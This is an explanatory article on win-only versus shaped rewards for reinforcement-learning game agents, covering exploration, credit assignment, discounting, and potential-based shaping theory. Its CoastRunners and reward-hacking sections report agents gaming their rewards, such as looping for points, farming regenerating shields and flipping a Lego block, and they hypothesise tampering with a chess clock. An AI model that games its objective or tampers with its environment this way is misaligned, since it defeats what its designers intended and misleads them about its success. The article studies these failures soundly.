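# Win-only and shaped rewards for agents that play long games: how the reward changes what they learn

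## What the agent is paid for, and when

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to events. In a game the obvious event is winning. Designers often add others, such as capturing a piece, holding territory or killing an enemy, because a program rewarded only at the end of a long game has very little to learn from. The choice of events to reward affects how fast the program learns, which strategies it finds and how its play goes wrong. Researchers have made different choices for role-playing games, Dota 2, StarCraft II, Go and, more recently, agents built on language models.

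### The vocabulary, on a chessboard

In chess, the *agent* is the program that picks the moves. The *state* is the position on the board, together with details such as whose turn it is. An *action* is a legal move, and OpenAI (2018) puts the average number available at 35. An *episode* is one game, from the opening position to the result. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible move a probability.

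Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected *return*. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return as the sum of discounted rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes, and if γ is lower, later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also learn a *value* for each state, which is a forecast of the return from that state onward under the current policy. If a win pays +1 and a loss −1, with no draws or discounting, a value of 0.2 corresponds to a forecast 60% chance of winning.

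### Results, bonuses and the game's own score

A *terminal-only* reward comes once, at the end of the episode, for the result. In chess, that would be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with 0 after every earlier move. Chess has no other built-in reward, as Goodman, Risi and Lucas point out in *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a study for the British defence ministry's research laboratory. In games that end in a win or a loss, "win-only" means the same as "terminal-only". A *sparse* reward is zero at almost every step, and terminal-only reward is its extreme case. An agent that gets a reward at each of five doors in a large maze has a sparse reward but not a terminal-only one.

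A *shaped* reward is the reward for the result plus intermediate rewards that the trainer adds to guide learning. A chess trainer might add 0.01 for capturing a pawn and 0.09 for capturing a queen. These additions can mislead the agent, since a player can capture a queen and then be checkmated. Goodman and colleagues describe the same problem in wargames with a seemingly sensible penalty for casualties and bonus for territory, because a good commander may have to accept losses now to take a position that decides the battle later. Potential-based shaping, in which the added reward is only the change in a score assigned to states, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

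A game's built-in score comes from the game's makers rather than the trainer, and they usually wrote it to entertain human players. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a treasure hunt that the player wins by reaching the exit before a spider eats them, while the score counts gold coins. A trainer who uses the coins as the reward adopts the makers' idea of progress, which may not match winning. In the boat racing game CoastRunners, the agent learned to collect points instead of finishing the race. Chess has no built-in score. The nine points commonly given to a queen are a teaching aid and not part of the rules.

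### Finding a first win

An agent rewarded only at the end of a game learns nothing until its results begin to differ, which is known as the *exploration* problem. If a win requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, an agent that chooses at random will win with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. With 30 choices, it will win about once in a billion. Until the first win, every episode returns a reward of zero, so the agent has no grounds for preferring one choice to another.

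Researchers study the difficulty of learning from a reward that comes only at the end with a toy task called the chain. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) describes a version in which the agent moves along a line of states and has two actions in each. The correct action moves it one step forward, the wrong one ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. The task picks the correct action for each state at random. If it were always "go right", a neural network could generalise from a few steps and solve the whole chain, which would hide the difficulty.

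The experience an agent needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps to the goal even when it mostly takes the action that looks best and only occasionally a random one. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) recounts this 1991 result of Whitehead's for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action. In practice, mostly greedy play can be worse than random play. In *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each method had 5,000 episodes. Random play solved a chain of length 11, but the mostly greedy agent solved only length 8, because it kept repeating a preferred action before any reward had justified the preference. The paper's own method, which trains a group of networks with deliberately different initial guesses, solved length 17. That is a large gain, since random play would need on the order of 131,000 episodes at that length, but a game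 of 17 binary choices is still very short.

Real games are usually easier than the chain. A poor move in chess seldom ends the game at once, and many different sequences lead to checkmate, so fewer choices have to be exactly right than the game has moves. Some games do come close to the chain, though. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) finds that the returns an untrained agent sees on the chain resemble those in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where an untrained agent rarely scores. The problem persists, and *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is motivated by agents that wander for long periods without any reward signal or settle into familiar behaviour that earns nothing.

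### An opponent who is equally bad

An untrained chess agent playing against a strong chess program is in much the same position as the agent on the chain. It loses every game, so its reward is always −1, which gives it no more information than a constant 0. *Self-play*, in which the agent's opponents are itself or its earlier versions, largely removes this obstacle, because one of two equally weak players can still win. Many chess games between players who move at random end in draws, but some end in checkmate, and those games provide a little evidence about which moves help.

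As the agent improves, so does its opponent. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls this a perfect curriculum, arguing that an opponent of comparable strength is the right challenge at any level. Arithmetic supports at least part of this claim. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, the variance of the result, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is x(1 − x). This is 0.25 between equals and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time, so the results of lopsided games are mostly predictable from both sides' records. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a matchmaking rule that uses the same expression to favour opponents near the agent's own level.

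"Perfect" is too strong, however. According to the same work, self-play can go round in circles, with an agent forgetting how to beat earlier versions of itself. A common remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents played 80% of their games against their current selves and 20% against past ones.

Training against earlier versions of itself may make an agent slightly weaker than training against its current self. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training regimes for a card game by testing the trained agents against Smart, a fixed scripted player. With PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, agents trained against their current selves won 43.5% of the time, and agents trained only against earlier versions won 40.6%. With a second algorithm, the figures were 32.5% and 28.8%. More surprisingly, agents that used the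 second algorithm and trained only against Smart won 29.9% of the time, less than the 32.5% for agents that trained against their current selves and had never met Smart. These gaps of a few percentage points in one card game are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that an agent learns more from an opponent that starts weak and improves than from one that is strong from the start.

None of this helps in a single-player game, because the agent has no equally unskilled opponent to beat and nothing makes a distant goal easier to reach.

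### One number for thousands of moves

Once some games end in wins, the agent has to work out which of its actions caused them. This is the *credit assignment* problem, which Pignatelli and colleagues, in their survey, trace to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. They distinguish it from exploration with a simple task in which the agent must pick up a key and later use it to open a door with a reward behind it. Completing the whole sequence for the first time is a problem of exploration. If the agent has done that and still fails to learn that the key mattered, the problem is credit assignment. According to the survey, several standard algorithms often fail in this way when their successes are few and isolated. It is an open question how many successes a method needs before it starts to improve.

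An agent may win a chess game in 40 moves despite a blunder on move 12 that its opponent overlooked. The final +1 then rewards the blunder as well as the good moves. The difference shows only over many games, because the blunder turns up more often in losses. If one move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51% compared with its alternative, and the agent learns only from final results, it needs about 20,000 games with each move for that difference to reach twice its statistical error. If the difference is a tenth of a percentage point, it needs about two million with each.

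Longer games make this worse. OpenAI counts about 20,000 decisions in a game of Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It says chess usually ends before 40 moves and Go before 150. Most of the 20,000 decisions are small adjustments that must each change the chance of winning by far less than one percentage point.

Learning algorithms can reduce the noise by assuming that recent actions matter most. This works when the cause lies close to the reward, but Pignatelli and colleagues observe that otherwise the actions just before success get credit even if an early one decided the outcome. Value estimates also help. If the forecast for a chess position drops from 0.6 to 0.1 right after a move, the agent can blame the move without waiting for the end of the game. But under a terminal-only reward, the agent can learn these forecasts only from final results. An intermediate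 reward gives the agent earlier feedback by scoring an event soon after the actions that caused it.

### How far ahead the agent can see

The discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count now. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its size, so over a long game, small differences in γ greatly change the weight of distant rewards. During one training run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, and it gives the corresponding half-lives as 46 seconds and five minutes of game time. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a still higher value for the system, about 0.99984. The weights below are calculated from γᵏ.

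| Discount factor | Half-life in Dota 2 | 40 steps away | 1,000 steps away | 20,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 92% | 13.5% | practically nothing |
| 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 99% | 74% | 0.25% |
| 0.99984 | about 10 minutes | 99% | 85% | 4% |

Any of the three would work for chess. But at the start of a full-length Dota 2 game, discounting with γ = 0.998 shrinks a win-only reward to almost nothing.

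The discount factor also determines whether an agent favors a shaped reward or the result of the game when the two conflict. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now, but only by giving up a win worth 5 points that lies 1,000 steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.998, the win is worth 0.68 points now, so the policy with the higher return takes the point and loses the game. Raising the discount factor to 0.9997 without changing the rewards makes the win worth 3.7 points now, so the better policy forgoes the point to win.

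Discounting is still useful because it reduces noise. The further ahead the return reaches, the more it depends on chance and on later decisions that have nothing to do with the present one. A long horizon includes the win in the return, but it also makes the estimate of each action's effect less reliable.

### Three faults

Accounts of game-playing agents that misbehave often run together three faults with different causes.

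*Reward farming* is repeatedly collecting intermediate reward instead of pursuing the result the designer wanted. For example, a hypothetical chess agent that gets a small reward for every check could keep checking a bare king until the fifty-move rule turns a won game into a draw. The usual symptom is that the agent's return rises while its share of wins does not. A purely terminal reward prevents farming because it provides no intermediate reward to collect.

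*Exploitability* is how much an opponent who has studied a policy can win against it. A chess agent might beat every grandmaster but lose each time to a strange advance of the rook's pawn that never came up in its training games. The reward may be right in this case, and the fault is in what the agent has practised. Average results will not reveal this weakness. The direct test is to freeze the policy and have a person or another learning agent search for a way to beat it.

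*Environment tampering* is getting the rewarded result by changing or abusing the environment's software or rules instead of playing the game. For example, a chess agent might set its opponent's clock to zero and win on time. The record shows an ordinary win, so only checking how the agent won will reveal the tampering. A win-only reward doesn't prevent this, because the agent still gets the reward when it wins by tampering.

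## CoastRunners, where collecting points replaced finishing the race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on it, using the game's own score as the reward. The agent learned to circle in one spot collecting points, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Researchers often cite this behavior as an example of reward farming.

### The experiment

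In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that a high-scoring player would also finish the race, and it included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games.

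The assumption failed because three of the targets, in an isolated lagoon, reappear after a boat knocks them over. The agent learned to turn in a large circle there and hit each target just as it came back. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track, it scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players. Clark and Amodei give no raw scores, number of training runs or number of human players, so the 20% is hard to generalise from. But one such agent is enough to show that a boat could earn a high score by repeatedly hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

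OpenAI had a practical reason for using the score. The game ran in Universe, software that let an agent play through the screen, keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) explains that researchers could read success in Atari games from the program's memory, but Flash browser games stored this information in too many different ways. Many of them showed a score, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read it off the screen. CoastRunners was probably one of these browser games, although *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls it an Atari game. The paper adds that using the in-game score as the reward was also standard for Atari games.

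### Score or shaping reward?

In *Specification gaming*, DeepMind researchers Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) later described the case differently. They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they give the boat as an example of badly designed reward shaping. The agent received a shaping reward for hitting blocks along the track, they write, and this changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

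The targets in CoastRunners lie along the route, so a boat that hits them is usually making progress, and it earns the points long before the finish. The points are not potential-based, because a boat circling in the lagoon loses no points when it leaves a target and can collect the same points on the next circle.

But OpenAI used the score written by the game's makers as the whole reward, rather than adding a shaping term to a reward for the result. A trainer who has added a faulty shaping term can delete it and still have a reward for the result. OpenAI mentions no points for finishing in CoastRunners, so removing the points for hitting targets might have left the agent with no reward at all.

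Specification gaming also includes failures other than reward farming. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming, including some in which agents exploited simulator bugs. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The designers had described the desired result too loosely, and a reward for the result alone can fail in the same way, even with no small rewards to collect in a loop.

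Whether such behaviour counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the experiment. If researchers only want to know how well an algorithm maximises a given reward, an unexpected route to a high score is a good sign. CoastRunners was part of a benchmark for measuring this, and the agent scored higher than people did. Krakovna and colleagues also argue that exact specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a weaker algorithm may never find the loophole. The lagoon loop needed careful timing, so a less skilled agent might have missed it, followed the course and appeared to behave as intended.

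### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose, as an invented example, that finishing the race earns 1 and each of ten targets on the course earns 0.1, so an agent that hits them all and finishes earns 2. Three other targets sit in a lagoon and reappear after being hit. One circle through them takes 10 steps and earns 0.3, so an agent that circles for a whole 1,000-step episode earns 30, with no discounting. The reward for finishing would have to be more than 29 for completing the course to earn more than circling.

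With a finishing reward above 29, racing without looping earns more than looping for the whole episode, but this threshold depends on the episode's length. With 2,000 steps, looping earns 60, so the finishing reward has to exceed 59. The table also includes a policy that loops for as long as possible and then races, assuming that the race takes 200 steps and that getting from the lagoon to the start takes no time.

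| Policy | Finish pays 1, 1,000 steps | Finish pays 30, 1,000 steps | Finish pays 30, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race honestly | 2 | 31 | 31 |
| Loop until time runs out | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Loop, then race at the end | 26 | 55 | 85 |

However large the finishing reward is, a boat that loops first and finishes the race later scores higher than one that races straight to the finish, because both collect the finishing reward but only the first also collects the lagoon points. This does no harm if the designer cares only about whether the boat finishes, but if the boat is supposed to finish quickly, a larger finishing reward doesn't solve the problem.

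A similar problem occurred with a real shaping term in *OVRL-V2* (2023), which studies agents that navigate to the place where a given picture was taken. The reward, taken from earlier work, rewarded agents for stopping at the goal and for turning towards it within a certain radius. Turning away lost the agent reward inside the radius but not outside it. The agent learned to enter and leave the radius repeatedly to collect the turning reward, even though it could also earn reward for stopping at the goal.

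In the boat example, a simpler fix would be to reward each target only once per episode. The lagoon would then be worth 0.3 in total, and finishing the race would earn more than looping even with a finishing reward of 1, whatever the episode length. Dharna and colleagues also attribute the circling to reappearing items, and they think a different layout or a course without the lagoon would probably have prevented it. They report the same pattern in small StarCraft II battles, where agents were rewarded for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One faction's shields regenerate, and the agents let the shields recover so they could damage them again instead of killing the units.

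### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give a formal definition of the fault. The *true reward* expresses what the designer wants, and the *proxy* is the reward that the agent is trained on. Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair of rewards is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

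J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. In the boat example, if the true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, then with the original finishing reward, switching from racing to looping raises the proxy return from 2 to 30 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.

Raising the finishing reward to 30 doesn't make the proxy unhackable if policies can involve chance. One finish is then worth 300 target hits. Suppose the agent switches to a riskier route that hits four more targets on average but lowers its chance of finishing by one percentage point. On average, it gains 0.4 from the targets and loses 0.3 from missed finishes, so the proxy return rises while the true return falls. A larger finishing reward would only raise the number of extra hits needed to offset the same drop in the chance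 of finishing.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return, or if both rank all policies in the same order. An agent can't learn anything from a reward of the first kind. The second condition holds, for example, if the proxy is double the true reward.

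This is because expected return is a weighted sum. Each action in each state contributes its reward multiplied by how often the policy takes it there, with later occasions discounted. Small changes to a stochastic policy can shift these frequencies in many directions. If the two rewards assign different relative values to any of the things the agent can trade off, some small change will raise expected return under one reward and lower it under the other.

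The result still holds when only policies whose proxy return is within a fixed margin of the best are considered, or only policies that almost always take the same action in a given state.

A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, allows more unhackable proxies. If at least two of the policies visit states or take actions with different frequencies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although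 its true reward is lower.

Even the good proxy fails once chance is involved. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. If it instead cleans only the attic, but does so every time, the proxy return rises to 1 while the true return falls to 1.

A finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a particular proxy is safe, either. If the boat can only finish the race or loop for 1,000 steps, a finishing reward of 30 is unhackable, but a finishing reward of 1 is not. In practice, a trainer might restrict the policies by keeping the agent close to known good behaviour, but "close" is hard to define. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained network and explores nearby weight settings that preserve its performance.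 In a simple test environment, this search exposed a reward-hacking strategy.

The definition is strict, and a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The definition treats a negligible loss of true return the same as a total loss. It also counts cases where training would never find the truly better policy, and Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. To give a sense of how often hacking occurs in practice, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who used deliberately imperfect proxies and found hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

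*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small replica of the boat race that allows a cleaner test than the original, because it scores the intended result separately. A boat moves around a ring of tiles and earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. A second measure, hidden from the agent, counts net clockwise progress around the track in 100 steps. The boat earns as many points by stepping back and forth over one arrow tile as by driving around the track.

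Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run, with 20 runs each, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect high reward by going back and forth, and both scored poorly on the hidden measure. In this replica, going back and forth perfectly earns the same reward as completing laps perfectly, so the problem is milder than in CoastRunners, where looping earned more reward than racing. The tie still makes the reward hackable, because a boat that completes laps but wastes a few steps earns less than one that goes back and forth without error.

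### What a finish-only reward would have changed

If OpenAI had rewarded the agent only for finishing the race, circling in the lagoon would have earned it nothing, no matter how long the episode lasted or where the targets were.

A reward only for finishing would still not quite match the goal that OpenAI describes, because a slow finish would earn as much as a fast one. Discounting would help by making later finishes worth less. A reward for finishing first would also include the goal of beating the other boats, but an untrained agent would earn it less often.

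The main drawback of rewarding only the finish would have been that the agent had more trouble learning. OpenAI reports no finish-only run on CoastRunners, so how much more is unknown. But suppose a course has ten stretches, each with a target, and an untrained agent gets through each stretch a quarter of the time. About one episode in four brings some reward if targets give points, compared with about one in a million if only finishing does.

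Clark described this difficulty in the same period in *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, which showed a random agent stuck in another racing game, Neon Racer. OpenAI responded by having its agents start by imitating recorded human play. This would suit a finish-only reward, since most people try to complete the course and an agent that copies them is more likely to reach the finish. OpenAI also suggested imitation as a remedy for the CoastRunners fault, along with human feedback on the agent's behaviour and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It warned that such an inference could go wrong in a game with different stakes.

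A finish-only reward would also have needed a reliable way to detect the finish. When OpenAI later introduced Gym Retro, a successor to Universe, it wrote that Universe's environments were often unreliable because they detected the state of a game from the screen. Occasionally missing a finish would have slowed learning, but falsely detecting one could have done more damage, because an agent that found a way to trigger the error repeatedly would have earned reward without finishing the race.

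## Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A trainer can reward an agent for gaining ground and take the same reward back when it loses that ground, so that the agent can't build up reward by repeatedly gaining and losing the same ground. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage by them in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It was rewarded for the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and not penalised for the rest. Unlike the points in CoastRunners, this reward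 was the trainers' own addition.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states that leads to a goal. Each step along the row costs 1, in either direction, and the step into the goal earns 100. A trainer who wants the agent to find the goal sooner adds 3 for each step forward along the row. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still costs 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1. Going straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Without discounting or a time limit, an agent that goes back and forth 107 times earns more than that, and it can still go to the goal afterwards.

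The trainer can fix this by giving the four states the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in that number to the reward for each step. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4, so going forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the trainer added anything.

### The theorem and why it holds

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general result. Let Φ, the *potential*, be any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the trainer adds

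F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the agent's discount factor. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. The potential need not be a good guide to the game for this to hold.

The proof is short if one adds up the shaping rewards along an episode. For three steps, from s₀ to s₃, with later rewards discounted as usual, the sum is

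[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*. For an episode of T steps,

total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential, Φ(s₀), is fixed before the agent acts, so it is the same for every policy. The other term depends on the potential of the last state. In an episode that never ends, this term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed bounds. If the episode ends, the trainer can make the term zero by setting the potential of the final state to 0. Either way, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

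This result is stronger than the theorem. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to every policy, not only the optimal ones, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. The shaped and original rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, which makes the pair "unhackable" in Skalse and colleagues' terms, even when policies involve chance.

Without the γ in the formula, an agent can gain reward by moving back and forth between two states. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the states have potentials 0 and 1. With γ included, moving up gives a reward of 0.99. Moving back gives −1 one step later, which is −0.99 after discounting, so the round trip adds nothing. If the trainer leaves out γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), moving up gives 1, while moving back still gives −0.99 after discounting. The first round trip then adds 0.01, and each later one adds slightly less.

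Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other form of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the trainer knows more about the game. Suppose two routes connect the same two states, and the added reward is higher on one of them. If the original reward slightly favours the other route, the addition can make the worse route look better. A trainer who knows the game's dynamics may be able to rule this out. For instance, *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) points out that an added reward is harmless in an endless discounted task if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. But checking this requires the probability of every transition, which a trainer of a game-playing agent rarely has. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

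### The boat race again

Suppose the trainer in the invented boat race keeps the reward of 1 for finishing, drops the points for targets and adds a potential equal to the fraction of the course completed, with γ = 1. The lagoon lies between 40% and 43% of the way round. A boat circling there earns 0.03 moving forward and loses 0.03 returning, so each full circle earns nothing overall, however long the boat keeps circling.

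A boat that races properly earns 0.1 for each tenth of the course. On the last step, from 99% of the course to the finish line, it receives the finishing reward of 1, but the potential falls from 0.99 to 0, so the step earns only 0.01. Its total return is 1, the same as without shaping. Shaping spreads the finishing reward over the course, and a boat that runs out of time at 40% loses the 0.4 it has earned.

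The shaped reward also keeps the original reward's faults, such as rewarding a slow finish as much as a fast one. If the designer corrects this with discounting or a penalty for each step, potential-based shaping will also preserve the resulting preference for faster finishes.

### The potential of the final state

The guarantee fails if the final state has a nonzero potential, because the agent's actions affect which final state it reaches. Grześ gives an example with two endings. The first earns a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, the first ending yields 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless first ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 for the first and 109.9 for the second.

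This could happen in a less extreme version of the boat race. Suppose the boat can take two routes and sometimes breaks down on each, which ends the episode.

| Route | Chance of finishing | Breakdowns occur at | Return if the final potential is 0 | Return if the boat keeps its final potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inshore | 50% | 10% of the course | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Open water | 45% | 90% of the course | 0.45 | 1.40 |

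If the boat keeps its final potential, a finish is worth 2 and a breakdown is worth the distance covered. The open-water route then has the higher return, although the boat finishes less often on it. Neither route involves looping, so a trainer who watched only for loops would miss the problem.

Grześ's rule sets the potential to 0 for whichever state an episode stops in, even if the trainer cuts the episode off after a fixed number of steps. The same state can keep its usual potential in other episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step. That only moves the problem one state back, because the sum then ends in the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on what the agent did.

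With γ = 1, the best policy stays the same if all final states share the same potential, since a constant can't favour one of them. In Klassen's row of states, for example, the goal's potential of 9 does no harm because the goal is the only final state. With γ below 1, a shared positive potential would favour short episodes, since γᵀ shrinks as the episode length T grows.

The simpler fix for the boat race was to reward each target only once per episode. In terms of the rule, this amounts to a potential of 0.1 for each different target hit so far, except that the boat keeps the total at the end. A detour through the lagoon therefore still adds reward, whereas it would add none if the final potential were 0. Some reward schemes for language-model agents keep the final potential on purpose, to reward partial progress.

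### Several players

In a game with several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. The proof uses the telescoping sum again. If the other players' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return of each of one player's policies by −Φ(s₀), so that player's best replies stay the same. Grześ reports that Lu and colleagues independently proved the result for players who each have their own potential.

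Devlin and Kudenko expect similar results for games in which players see only part of the state, if the potential depends on what a player observes. They have good reason to, because the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum no matter what they are based on.

They also ran an experiment that shows how much the theorem leaves open. Two agents play a short game for a shared reward. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which earns 9, and a risky one, where each agent picks one of two actions. They earn 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. The three equilibria are the safe branch and the two ways of matching. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better to take the safe branch.

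Devlin and Kudenko trained agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. The agents learned to match 72% of the time without shaping, 100% of the time with a potential that rose along the path to a match, and never with a potential that rose towards a mismatch. The agents shaped towards a mismatch settled on the safe branch after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents took about 29,000 to settle. As the theorem implies, the agents shaped towards a mismatch did not learn to mismatch, even though the mismatch had the highest potential. Devlin and Kudenko then tried a reward that was not potential-based and gave 30 for reaching the mismatch. Those agents did learn to mismatch, because the bonus had made it an equilibrium.

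Grześ shows that the final-state rule also applies here. If the game ends as soon as the agents reach their result, and the mismatch keeps a large potential, the mismatch becomes an equilibrium again. With γ = 1 and no other potentials, any potential above 20 is enough, since the mismatch reward of −10 plus 20 equals the match reward of 10.

In two-player games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give each player the same expected result. So if shaping leads training to a different equilibrium, that matters less than it does in the matching game. But this argument applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, and self-play in a long game usually stops well short of one.

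### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For some algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing their initial estimates. These algorithms, which include Q-learning and the Sarsa algorithm Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle, store a *Q-value* for each action in each state. It estimates the return from taking that action and continuing from there. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its initial Q-values in each state s are higher by Φ(s). He proved that if both have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts throughout training.

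For example, suppose the boat moves from 40% to 50% of the course, with γ = 1 and no ordinary reward. A learner with starting values of 0 receives a shaping reward of 0.1, so its estimate was too low by 0.1. A learner without shaping starts with values of 0.4 and 0.5 for the two states, so its estimate for the first state was also too low by 0.1. Both learners raise their estimates by the same fraction of 0.1.

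The two learners' Q-values still differ by Φ(s) in every state s, but the difference is the same for all actions available there, so a learner that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values behaves the same way in both cases. The usual rules for choosing actions work this way, including taking the action with the highest Q-value except for occasional random choices. This equivalence also gives another reason for the final-state rule, because no actions follow a final state and its value is always 0.

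So the potential works as prior knowledge, which experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora concludes that if the learner keeps its values in a table, the trainer might as well set the starting values directly. This is hard to do with a neural network, so shaping remains the practical way to supply the same knowledge. His proof covers algorithms that learn values step by step, but not those that adjust action probabilities directly, such as PPO.

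Because of this equivalence, a poor potential can make a manageable search impractically long, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the starting Q-values are too low, a learner may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task before it first reaches the goal. High starting values avoid this in deterministic tasks, because when an action turns out worse than its estimate, the learner switches to one it has not tried.

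An informative potential can also have no effect. The R-max algorithm builds a model of the game from its experience, works out the best policy for that model, and treats anything it has not tried often enough as leading to an imaginary state of very high value. Grześ shows that if these imaginary states have a potential of 0, like final states, shaping leaves R-max's behaviour unchanged. R-max already follows the best policy for its current model, and shaping does not change that policy. To speed up the search, the trainer has to give promising untried states a higher potential than the others.

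### The best policy and the learned policy

The theorem concerns how policies compare, but training stops after a finite number of steps and may not reach the best one. Two agents with the same optimal policy can therefore learn very different policies. Shaping can change which policy training reaches, for better or worse, as it did in the matching game.

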